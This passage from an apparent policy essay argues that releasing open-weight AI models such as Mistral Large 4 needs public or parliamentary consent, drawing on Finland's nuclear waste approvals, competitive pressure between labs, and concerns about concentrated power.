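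Waiting for consent is harder for an AI developer, whose rivals may not wait. No other country was racing Finland to bury spent fuel, and the fuel could stay in the pools while STUK deliberated. If an AI developer waits, a competitor may publish something equivalent in the meantime, and the developer will have lost customers without preventing anything. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the site ai-today.org, reports OpenAI's own view that a company holding back alone can lose ground. It also reports OpenAI's proposal that all developers show adequate safeguards at each agreed threshold of capability, though the proposal does not specify the thresholds. Company leaders also disagree about whether to slow down. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) lists Dario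 Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI as supporters of a slowdown, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as favouring continued rapid development.

The argument from rivals is strong for a model like Mistral Large 4, because people can already download better ones. It is much weaker for the first model to reach some dangerous level of ability, because no equivalent is available elsewhere. Consent therefore matters most for these first models, and a procedure that treated every release alike would put most of its effort into releases where refusal makes the least difference.

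Letting only approved developers publish weights also concentrates power, because everyone else then depends on them and on whoever approves them. Stock told CNA that open weights protect users from being cut off. Large companies can also withstand a long procedure better than small ones. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wants mandatory national safety rules for the few laboratories at the frontier, but warns against letting them become "open-weights policy by another name". He adds that the laboratories largely set their own rules today, so public standards would reduce the concentration of power. OpenAI and Mistral are both arguing for their own business, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed American executives' warnings about existential danger as self-serving. But Lehane's point still holds, because without a public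 procedure the company, rather than the public, decides whether to publish.

A national parliament is the most plausible body to give consent, since it represents people who have no site in common. Finland's Parliament gave up voting on nuclear projects partly on the ground that such votes are administration, and the same objection would apply to a vote on Mistral Large 4. It would not apply to a law specifying which capabilities nobody may release as open weights without further approval, because parliaments ordinarily set general rules of that kind.
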